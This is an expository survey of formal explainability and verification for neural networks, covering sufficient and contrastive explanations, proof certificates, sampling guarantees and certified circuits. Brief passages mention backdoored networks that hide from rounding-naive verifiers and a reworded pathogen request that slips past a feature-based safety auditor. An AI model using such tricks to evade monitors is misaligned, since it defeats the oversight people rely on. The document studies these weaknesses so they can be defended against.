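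The direct way to explain a run of several steps is to join one copy of the network per step into a single large network and explain that, but the verification time can grow exponentially with the number of copies. Explaining each step separately is fast, but it holds more features fixed than necessary. For example, if the target's position can't change during a run, holding it fixed at the first step also fixes it at every later step, so the later steps don't need to hold it again. A third method runs the deletion algorithm through the steps in order, taking into account what the earlier steps already fix, and needs only one copy of the network per query.

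The fourth method uses the duality. It looks for contrastive explanations of one step at a time, then works backwards to check whether the altered input could have occurred in the run. If that requires changing features at earlier steps, the program adds those features to the explanation. If the altered input could not have occurred even with earlier changes, the program discards the explanation. Once it has all the contrastive explanations for the run, it computes a smallest hitting set. Bassan and colleagues expected this to be fast because neural networks are sensitive to small changes, which makes small contrastive explanations easy to find.

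They trained agents to move through a grid with obstacles, using eight features per step, and recorded 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps. Including the shorter runs contained in these, they had 931 runs to explain, with a time limit of three hours per step.

| Method | What it guarantees | Mean seconds | Mean features held | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one network | Minimal | 304 | 33 | 98% |
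| Each step separately | Sufficient | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| Steps in order | Minimal | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Contrastive explanations, then hitting set | Smallest | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

The means cover only the runs that finished. The smallest explanations took an extra 38 seconds to find but had less than half as many features as the minimal ones from the third method. Without contrastive explanations across steps, the search for a smallest explanation finished in only 29.8% of cases when it joined all steps into one network, and in 17.9% when it took the steps in order. Results for a robot that navigates with distance sensors were similar.

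### The largest networks so far

In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues computed exact explanations with no distance limit beyond each feature's own range. For tree ensembles, sufficient reasons averaged 9.0 features and took 1.5 seconds, while contrastive explanations averaged 2.0 features and took 0.8 seconds. For ReLU networks with only 24 hidden units, the averages were 19.7 features in 0.24 seconds and 2.1 features in 0.06 seconds. Contrastive explanations were much smaller, as in 2020, and half of them had just one feature.

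Programs for larger networks limit the distance and replace most exact tests with faster, less precise ones. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear formula to compute an upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. The formula gives the amount each rival's score can rise before that rival might win, and the most that freeing each feature could add to that score. A program can free any group of features whose combined additions do not exceed the allowed rise for any rival.

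In the paper's worked example, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Freeing feature A uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, feature B uses 7 and 4, and feature C uses 3 and 3. The program frees C first because the largest share C uses of either budget is 30%, compared with 40% for A and 70% for B. It can then free A, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing B too would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so B stays fixed.

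Adding up the costs solves a problem with testing features in parallel. A program can test several features at the same time, because any feature that lets the class change when freed alone must be held. But features that are harmless to free alone may not be harmless to free together. In the plant, freeing only sensor 1 or only sensor 3 changes nothing, but freeing both lets the plant keep running.

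After each round, the program computes tighter bounds for the features that are still held and tries again. The resulting set is sufficient within ε, but it may not be minimal, because the bounds overestimate what the rivals can gain. To make it minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues search for adversarial examples that show which features must stay, then run an exact program called VeriX+ on the rest. They compared this with VeriX+ alone on small networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs:

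| Network | VeriX+ alone: features held, seconds | Bounds only: features held, seconds | Bounds, then VeriX+: features held, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 | 225, 8.8 | 224, 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 | 122, 5.6 | 114, 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 | 333, 5.3 | 333, 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 | 322, 7.4 | 322, 138.1 |

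Using the bounds alone was up to 25 times faster than VeriX+ and gave smaller sets on three of the four networks. VeriX+ guarantees minimal sets, but the ones it found on those three networks weren't the smallest. On the fourth, the fully connected network for signs, the bounds alone gave larger sets.

These explanations are long for such a limited guarantee. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, and ε was 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, so the guarantee covers only faint changes to the other pixels. For the fully connected digit network, more than a quarter of the 784 pixels had to be held fixed. That network has two hidden layers of 10 units each, which makes it smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, although its input is much larger.

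The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues tried was ResNet-2B, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and has more than 4,000 ReLU units. They describe their results as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. They rely on the bounds because exact methods are intractable at this size, but the bounds become looser as networks get deeper. Even small language models have around a billion parameters, so exact explanation is still far from feasible at the scale of the models people use most.

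Another way to shorten explanations is to replace pixels with concepts that people recognise. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines sufficient reasons as minimal sets of concepts needed for a classification, and contrastive explanations as minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes it. For misclassified images, contrastive explanations identify changes that would correct the result. A few concepts are easier to read than 300 pixels, but the explanation also depends on how well the method recognises and erases each concept.

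## Proofs and samples in place of a missing witness

The algorithms for computing sufficient reasons rely on a verifier to establish that a set of features has no counterexample. The recipient of the explanation can't confirm this with a few runs of the model, because checking sufficiency is coNP-complete for neural networks and a true claim has no known short witness. The developer can instead supply a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that may be very long but that a simpler program can check. Or the developer can make the weaker claim that the class almost always stays the same when the other features vary, and support it by running the model with random values for those features.

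### How a verifier rules out every completion

A ReLU unit has two phases: inactive, when it outputs 0, and active, when it outputs its weighted sum. Within either phase the unit is linear, which makes it easy to reason about. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe how the verifier Marabou uses this. For a sufficiency claim, the search goes as follows:

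1. Write down the linear constraints on a counterexample: the values of the held features, the ranges of the free ones, the network's weighted sums, and the condition that another class wins.
2. Give these constraints to a linear programming solver. If they have no solution, there is no counterexample.
3. If the solver finds a solution in which every ReLU unit has the right output, that solution is a counterexample.
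4. Otherwise, pick a unit and repeat the search twice, once with the unit inactive and once with it active.

Suppose a loan classifier has two features, x and t, each from 0 to 1, and one ReLU unit z = ReLU(3t − 2). It approves an application if the score x + t − z is above 1/2. The instance x = 1, t = 0 scores 1, and the claim is that x = 1 is enough for approval.

With x held at 1, a counterexample needs 1 + t − z ≤ 1/2, which means z ≥ t + 1/2. Suppose the solver's only constraints are that t and z both lie between 0 and 1 and that z ≥ 3t − 2. It can then return t = 0 and z = 1. But the unit outputs 0 when t = 0, so no real input produces this pair, and the verifier has to split on the unit's phase.

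| Phase | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | z ≤ 0, −t ≤ 0, t − z ≤ −1/2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/2 |
| Active | z − 3t ≤ −2, t ≤ 1, t − z ≤ −1/2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/2 |

In each branch, if we multiply each inequality by its number in the third column and add the results, both variables cancel and a false inequality remains. So neither branch contains a counterexample. Each list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector. By Farkas's lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers produce a contradiction like this.

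The certificate for the loan claim is a tree with one split and a Farkas vector at each of its two leaves. A checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm that the branches cover both phases, that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below 0.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that if a set of linear inequalities in d variables has no solution, then some d + 1 or fewer of them are enough to show it. Both branches above reach this limit, with two variables and three inequalities. When the constraints are purely linear, either answer therefore has a short proof, which is a solution if one exists and a Farkas vector if not.

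Certificates get long because of the splits. A network with N units has 2^N combinations of phases, and in the worst case the tree needs a separate branch for each, which is about 2 × 10^90 branches for 300 units.

Verifiers avoid most splits by deriving tighter bounds first. The graph of a ReLU unit never rises above the straight line between its end points. In the example, the end points are z = 0 at t = 0 and z = 1 at t = 1, so z ≤ t. This contradicts z ≥ t + 1/2, so no split is needed. But the certificate must then include a proof of the new bound as a lemma, so a verifier that derives many bounds can produce a long certificate even when the tree is small.

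### How large certificates get

Isac and colleagues measured certificates for the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, testing four properties of each. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues give an example of an ACAS Xu property in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025): if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Like a sufficiency claim, this property rules out certain outputs for every input in a given region.

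When a property held, Marabou's certificate contained 302,021 proof vectors on average, one for each leaf or lemma. Each vector has one entry for every linear equation that describes the network, so it can have hundreds of entries. When a property fails, the counterexample is a single input of five numbers, which give the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft.

Many of the lemmas are unnecessary, because Marabou stores every bound it derives, even those it never uses. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each contradiction and keep only the lemmas it depends on. They then remove any of these that the contradiction can hold without. For example, if the right-hand side is −2 and replacing a derived bound with the original, looser one would add only 1, the sum is still negative, so they can remove the lemma. Together, these steps cut the average ACAS Xu certificate to 52,890 vectors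 and the mean checking time from 66 to 8 seconds.

| Networks | ReLU units | Proof vectors, before and after | Seconds to check, before and after | Seconds to verify, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 | 266 → 295 |
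| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |

These averages cover only the queries that every version of the program solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Before the reduction, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. When the program removed unused lemmas during the search, without the second step, none did. The number of properties proved rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then hit the five-hour time limit.

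Even the robot networks, with 32 units, needed thousands of vectors. This is far below the worst case, since 32 units have more than four billion combinations of phases. For the digit network, checking the original certificates took longer on average than the verifier's search. Proving the property for a smaller network may also shorten certificates. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, with an added proof that the result carries over, but they have not yet tested it.

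The deletion algorithm makes one query per feature, but the recipient of the explanation needs a certificate only for the final set, or one per rival class if the verifier treats the classes separately. The counterexamples from the failed removals prove that the set is minimal. For the digit reader's 40 pixels, the full evidence would be nine certificates and 40 counterexample images.

### Errors that certificates catch

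If a verifier returns a false counterexample, running the model on it exposes the mistake. A false report that there is no counterexample looks like a true one, so a verifier bug that causes one can go unnoticed for years.

Rounding is a common source of such errors. Verifiers usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so a small rounding error can change whether a sum comes out above or below 0. People can also exploit rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has "proved". Another team built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

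*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that an independent program, Carcara, can check them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs were valid. On a set of networks for control systems, Carcara rejected two proofs. In another case, PICID reported no counterexample, although the verifier Marabou had found one. PICID had marked some steps of that proof as unproven, so a user could see where the search might have gone wrong, and without the proof would have seen only the wrong answer.

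Producing detailed proofs slows a verifier down. NeuralSAT, whose proofs are less detailed, established 135 ACAS Xu properties in an average of 76 seconds each, while PICID established 110 in an average of 618 seconds each, even on 16 cores. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed their check within the time and memory limits, compared with 98 of PICID's. NeuralSAT's checker also has to solve optimisation problems itself, using floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of error as the verifier.

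The checker can have bugs too. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) writes that Marabou's first checker was a C++ program with floating-point arithmetic, which raised the question of why anyone should trust it. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote the first checker for neural network proofs that was itself proved correct, using Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving them correct. According to the PICID paper, this checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only for small networks. Carcara handles larger proofs, and although nobody has proved it correct, it is much smaller than PICID and therefore easier to inspect.

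Gokavarapu's certificates use exact fractions. A solver may search with floating-point numbers, as long as the multipliers it outputs are fractions that pass an exact check. The proof that this check is sound takes a few lines. If some input satisfied all the inequalities, multiplying them by the non-negative multipliers and adding them up would give another true inequality. But the checker has confirmed that the result is "0 is at most a negative number", which is false, so no such input exists. Gokavarapu's worked examples have at most two ReLU units, so they are small enough to check by hand.

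A valid certificate still doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in a deployed system. It applies to the network computed with exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the rounded result can depend on the order of additions, which may differ between machines and which the standard file format for networks doesn't specify. PICID's certificates also don't cover the preprocessing step that simplifies the network before the search. A counterexample avoids these problems because anyone can run it on the deployed program.

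*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) reports that the first work on certifying explanations, rather than single verifier answers, covered monotone classifiers, and it leaves other models to future research. Monotone classifiers are an easy case because one run on the worst completion already checks sufficiency, so certification mainly guards against mistakes in the program that computes the explanation. Neural networks need certification more, but their certificates are much larger.

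### Claiming a high probability instead

A weaker claim can avoid the need for a long proof. Given a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold δ, such as 0.99, a set S is δ-sufficient if a random input that agrees with the instance on S gets the same class with probability at least δ. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses the name "δ-relevant set" and treats ordinary sufficient sets as the special case δ = 1.

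One can test such a claim by holding the features in S fixed, drawing the others at random and running the model. Suppose the model gives the same class for all 299 independent completions. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99^299, or about 0.0495, so the test rules out such a rate at 95% confidence. 298 draws would not be quite enough, because the bound would be just over 5%.

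| Failure rate to rule out | Draws without a failure, 95% confidence | Draws without a failure, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Raising the confidence takes few extra draws, but each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many. The number of features doesn't affect how many draws are needed. For the digit reader, 299 images without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, although the 40 pixels have 2^744 completions.

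A failure among the draws is a counterexample, so it disproves ordinary sufficiency. The weaker claim, that failures are rare, may still hold, but allowing one failure raises the number of draws needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% from 299 to 473.

Unlike a witness, a sample is only as trustworthy as the person who drew it. If the true failure rate is 1%, about one in 20 batches of 299 completions will contain no failures. A developer who draws 20 batches can expect one to pass and could publish only that one. The receiver should therefore draw the completions, or at least choose the random numbers after the developer has committed to the set. An honest developer can also get a misleading pass by testing many candidate sets on the same batch. The chosen set may have passed by luck, so it needs to be tested on a fresh batch.

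### What random completions miss

Random draws would almost certainly miss the one exceptional image that an added ReLU unit can create in the digit reader. Such a rare failure doesn't matter for many purposes, but an attacker who knows about the image can submit it every time. The failure rate under random draws doesn't measure how often failures occur on inputs that someone has searched for.

Rare failures can also matter without an attacker. A system with a failure rate of one in a million that makes a million decisions a day fails about once a day. Ruling out that failure rate takes about three million successful draws.

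The result also depends on the distribution. With sensor 1 held at high, the plant shuts down if sensor 2 is high or if sensors 3 and 4 are both high.

| How the other sensors behave | Probability of a shutdown |
|---|---|
| Each is high half the time, independently | 62.5% |
| Each is high 10% of the time, independently | 10.9% |
| Sensor 2 always matches sensor 1 | 100% |

The control system and the explanation are the same in all three rows. The last row may be the most realistic, since both pressure sensors could be measuring the same tank. But then the high probability comes from the shared tank, and it disappears if sensor 2 breaks.

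*Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, notes that accurately approximating the true distribution is often computationally infeasible. Researchers commonly assume that features are independent, or use a dataset instead of the true distribution. Assuming independence makes sampling easy, but it can produce inputs that never occur, such as digit images in which most pixels are random noise. A dataset contains realistic inputs, but perhaps none, apart from the instance itself, that match the instance on all 40 pixels. A developer who reports a probability should also report where the completions came from.

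### Early tests of Anchors

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a model's decisions by sampling. It treats the model as a black box and searches for a short rule under which the predicted class stays the same for a large enough share of sampled inputs, such as 95%.

From 2019, researchers checked explanations from Anchors and other black-box methods against exact reasoning about the models. Marques-Silva summarises the results as showing that black-box methods produce unsound explanations, meaning that the model assigns a different class to some inputs that match the explanation. There is evidence that these exceptions were not always rare.

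An Anchors rule is only meant to hold with high probability under the method's own way of sampling, so a single exception doesn't refute it. The exact methods also covered every possible input, including unrealistic ones. The tests still show that a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model approves" is misleading without its probability and distribution, because readers will take it for a guarantee.

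### When a larger set has a lower probability

Unlike an ordinary sufficient set, a δ-sufficient set can stop being δ-sufficient when a feature is added, because fixing that feature to its value in the instance may lower the probability of the class below δ.

Suppose sensor 3 now reads low and the other three read high, so the instance is (1,1,0,1). The pressure sensors cause the plant to shut down. If every free sensor is equally likely to be high or low, fixing sensor 1 at high gives a shutdown in 62.5% of completions. Fixing sensor 3 at low as well rules out a shutdown through the temperature sensors, so the shutdown depends only on sensor 2 and its probability falls to 50%. With δ = 0.6, {1} is therefore δ-sufficient, but the larger set {1,3} is not.

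This is a problem for the deletion algorithm. For example, a cross-check might compare two sensors that each read low, medium or high with equal probability. The check passes if both read high or if neither does. In the instance being explained, both read high.

| Sensors held at high | Probability that the check passes |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Either one | 1/3 |
| None | 5/9 |

With δ = 1/2, the deletion algorithm starts with both sensors and can't free either one, so it returns both. Yet the empty set also meets the threshold. Checking that no single feature can be freed therefore no longer proves that a set is minimal, and a full proof may have to consider every subset. The returned set meets the threshold, but it may be much larger than necessary.

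The hitting-set duality fails for the same reason. If a set hits every member of a collection, so does any larger set. Since {1} is δ-sufficient in the plant and {1,3} isn't, the δ-sufficient sets can't be the hitting sets of any collection. The complement rule still holds in a weaker form, in which S is δ-sufficient exactly when randomly changing the features outside S alters the class with probability at most 1 − δ. But one altered input no longer gives a set of features that every explanation must hit, so the algorithms that build up a list of contrastive explanations are no longer justified.

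### How hard the weaker claim is

Sampling can distinguish a probability of 99% from one of 98%, but not from one of 98.9999999%. Deciding exactly whether a set meets its threshold can require counting all the completions that keep the class, because a single completion can decide the answer. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) shows that this exact version of the problem is PP-hard. PP is the complexity class of questions about whether a majority of possibilities have some property, and it contains both NP and coNP.

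The paper also shows that deciding whether a small δ-sufficient set exists is NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP is NP with a subroutine assumed to answer any PP question in one step. It contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class for the same problem with ordinary sufficient sets, so weakening the claim from sufficient to δ-sufficient can make a smallest explanation harder to find.

Checking a set becomes easy again if a wrong answer is acceptable when the probability falls just short of δ. The problem is then in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error, and sampling is one such algorithm. Sampling makes it easy to check one set, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing among exponentially many sets.

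The effect of losing monotonicity is clearest in decision trees. For ordinary sufficiency, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal set in polynomial time. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find either a minimal or a smallest δ-sufficient set for every tree. The paper also finds tractable cases, including trees with a bounded "split number", a measure of their structure, and monotone yes-or-no classifiers for which a fast algorithm can count the completions that get class 1.

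Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard in the worst case. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) reports that, for general classifiers with n features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1 − α) of the smallest size, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. Returning all n features is always within a factor of n (unless the empty set is enough), so the best possible polynomial-time guarantee is hardly better than returning every feature. Bassan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks. These results don't rule out good approximations for linear models, and Marques-Silva reports practical algorithms for several families of classifiers.

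Averaging over all instances restores monotonicity. Bassan and colleagues define a global version as the probability that the class stays the same when one draws an instance at random, holds its features in S and redraws the rest. For the cross-check, this average is 41/81, or about 51%, with no sensor held, 56% with one held and 100% with both. Holding a sensor lowers the probability for some instances, but increases for other instances outweigh this.

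Because the average never falls when a feature is added, testing single removals is again enough to show that a set is minimal. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a minimal global set, even for neural networks. But the average can be high while the probability for the decision someone wants explained is low. A declined applicant who asks which facts settled their case learns little from a set of features that usually settles other people's cases.

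### Questioning a prover

An interactive proof can establish an exact claim about all completions without a short certificate. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a fast checker can test any coNP claim by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. For a sufficiency claim, the prover first states that the number of completions with another class is 0. The checker turns this count into a sum of values of a polynomial and asks about parts of the sum, fixing one variable at a time to a random number. A false first answer almost always forces the prover to give more false answers, until the checker can compute the last one directly and catch the error. The checker would almost certainly detect even one exceptional image among the digit reader's 2^744 completions. The prover must not be able to predict the random questions, so a transcript doesn't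 convince a third party who suspects that the checker and the prover colluded. The PICID paper mentions a related method, zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer convince others that a verification result is correct without revealing the network's weights. But these methods save work only for the checker. In the 1990 protocol, the prover has to add up values over all the completions, which in general takes exponential time.

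## The same duality among a network's internal components

The explanations so far have been about features of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a trained network computes its answers, make similar claims about the network's components. A component might be a single neuron or a convolutional filter, which responds to one small pattern wherever it appears in an image. A component's output is called its activation.

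A circuit is a set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour without help from the rest of the network. To test whether it does, researchers run the network on an input and replace the activations of all components outside the circuit, a technique called patching. The new values may be zeros, averages or activations from another input. The circuit is faithful if the patched network's output stays within a tolerance δ of the original network's output.

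A faithful circuit resembles a sufficient set of features, and patching the components outside the circuit corresponds to varying the features outside the set. The counterpart of a contrastive set is a blocking set, which contains at least one component from every faithful circuit. As with sufficiency, one counterexample refutes a claim that a circuit is faithful throughout some region. Here, a counterexample is a single input and set of replacement values for which the circuit fails.

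### Certifying a circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to prove two properties of circuits. A circuit is input-robust if, with fixed replacement values, its output stays within δ of the network's on every input close to given examples. It is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's on the examples themselves, for every set of replacement values that the full network produces on some input in a chosen region.

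A verifier checks one network at a time, but these properties compare a network with a circuit, so Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network. For input robustness, the network and the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit runs on an example while the full network runs on a second input, and extra connections copy the activations of the omitted components from the network into the circuit. To check both properties at once, they join three copies.

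Checking whether a circuit agrees with its network on every yes-or-no input is at least as hard as recognising tautologies. Suppose the network's last component computes a formula F, and the circuit contains every component except that one. If the missing component's output is replaced with 1, the circuit always outputs 1, so it agrees with the network on every input exactly when F is a tautology.

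### When removing one component at a time misleads

The deletion algorithm can remove components instead of features, but the circuit it returns may be far from minimal. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components, which always equals x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

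The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is faithful. Removing v2 alone leaves x2 XOR x1, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1, and removing v3 alone gives the same result. Removing both leaves v1, which is right on every input. Someone who tests only single removals would conclude that the circuit needs all three components, although v1 is enough.

The deletion algorithm does even worse when it starts from the whole network. It can remove v6, but removing any other component breaks the cancellation or loses x2, so it stops with five components.

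Repeating the passes until nothing more can be removed doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that removing any single remaining component would break the circuit. With 34 components, it can also take 595 checks instead of 34. A binary search by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham needs only about six checks, but it guarantees only that the circuit has at least one component whose removal would break it.

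### The condition for monotonicity

This problem doesn't arise with sufficient sets of features, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Adding components to a faithful circuit, however, can make it unfaithful. In the XOR network, for example, {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. Faithfulness is monotone if adding components never destroys it, and then one pass of the deletion algorithm finds a minimal circuit.

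Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone if a circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, and two conditions hold:

1. The region that supplies the replacement values contains the region of inputs.
2. If some components take certain values on one input in the replacement region, and other components take certain values on another, then some single input in the region produces all those values together.

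The reason is easiest to see for components in one layer. Suppose a circuit is faithful and we add a component c to it. c then keeps its value from the current input instead of receiving a replacement. By the first condition, that value was already a possible replacement, and by the second, it could occur together with any replacements for the other components. The larger circuit is therefore tested only on cases that the smaller one has already passed.

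The XOR network violates the second condition, because v2 and v3 always have the same value. If the replacements come from real runs, {v1} is still faithful, since the other components cancel. But {v1, v2} is unfaithful when v2 has its value from the current input and v3 has its value from a different one. If replacements could mix values from several inputs, {v1} would be unfaithful too, and v6 would be the only component that a faithful circuit could leave out.

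The second condition is very hard to meet for circuits that span several layers. In a fully connected network, the first layer's activations determine those of the second, so the values of the two layers can be combined freely only if each second-layer neuron has the same value throughout the region. Faithfulness may still be monotone without this condition, but this would have to be proved another way.

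### The duality for circuits

A set of components is called blocking if it shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. A smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set is therefore a smallest faithful circuit. Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons are related in the same way.

Monotonicity makes this relationship useful for computation. Showing that a set B is blocking normally requires ruling out every circuit that avoids B. If faithfulness is monotone, it is enough to test the largest of these circuits, the whole network without B, and a single failing case proves that B is blocking. This shortcut gives a wrong answer in the XOR network with zeros as replacements. The network fails without v1, but {v1} isn't blocking, because {v2, v4} is faithful.

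Hadad and colleagues use the shortcut to look for smallest circuits. Their program removes each component on its own, then each pair and each set of three, and records the removals that break the network. Under monotonicity, the size of a smallest set containing at least one component from each recorded removal is a lower bound on circuit size, as in the search for a smallest sufficient reason. If a verifier certifies that set as a circuit, it is a smallest circuit.

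### Experiments on image networks

The experiments compared certified circuits with circuits found the usual way, by testing them on a few sampled images. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's behaviour on three images, and the verifier then checked it on all slightly altered versions of those images. The largest allowed change to a pixel ranged from 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the network.

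| Network | Components | Sampled circuits: mean size | Sampled circuits that failed | Certified circuits: mean size | Mean time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 80.8% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 72.4% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Colour photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 53.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 90.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

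The failure rates leave out the 1% to 5% of checks that timed out. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit, and certification was thousands of times slower. But certification added at most about three components on average, so most of the sampled circuits failed because they lacked a few components.

Certified circuits need more components as the region grows. When the digit pixels could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, every sampled circuit failed, and certified circuits needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average.

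A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the replacement values. It tested circuits that researchers would have accepted after replacing the other components with zeros or averages. These circuits failed in 37% to 67% of the cases that the verifier could decide. The verifier couldn't decide 31% of the cases for the colour photographs. For the network used on those photographs, each certified circuit took 90 minutes and kept 66 of the 72 filters, so it hardly simplifies the network.

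Hadad and colleagues tested the duality only on the digit network, with 50 images. No certified circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it. In some runs the hitting set itself passed verification. These results fit the theorem, but the bounds depend on monotonicity, and the paper doesn't report checking the second condition for this network, which has two hidden layers.

All four networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and testing all removals of up to three neurons still took thousands of verifier queries per image.

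### Features in language models

Researchers often explain language models using a second network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of "features", each with a readable label. A transcoder does the same for the output of one of the model's processing steps.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay active when the wording changes. In five model families with up to about 2 billion parameters, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. In the worst layer, the overlap averaged between 0.27 and 0.70. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In one example,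 a request activated features about cultivating a pathogen before it was reworded and features about workplace culture afterward, so a safety auditor who relied on the features would have let the reworded request through.

Each such paraphrase shows that the features can change at least that much, but another paraphrase might change them more. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier on one layer of GPT-2. Even after retraining the autoencoder to be more robust, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive. The instability comes partly from the model itself, since its prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-word substitutions.

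Their guarantees cover one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of paraphrases through a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words. It certifies statements about attention, such as which words receive the most, for a whole neighbourhood of inputs instead of one.

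### Can understanding a network shorten a proof?

All this work uses proofs to check explanations. An explanation might also make a proof shorter, since someone who knows how a network works may not need to consider as many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model's task was to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

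The goal was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but the record of that computation is a very long proof. Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy what they attend to. They used this finding to write shorter proofs.

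| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Mean accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention computes a weighted average, so if the model is right on the simpler sequences that can be made from a sequence's numbers, it is also right on that sequence.

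The third proof saves another factor of 16 but loses 25 points, because it takes the worst case for each part of the model separately, and those worst cases may be incompatible. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y lies between 0 and 10, and z is −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 and −1, for a total of −11. The correction moves the average of g over z, which is y, from g to f. The two parts become 0 and z, and their minimums add up to −1.

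Gross and colleagues found that proofs that used more understanding of the model tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. But they also found an obstacle that may get worse in larger networks. An explanation always leaves out small, apparently random parts of the weights. The resulting errors mostly don't add up in practice, but a proof that can't show why has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, this assumption made the bound useless.

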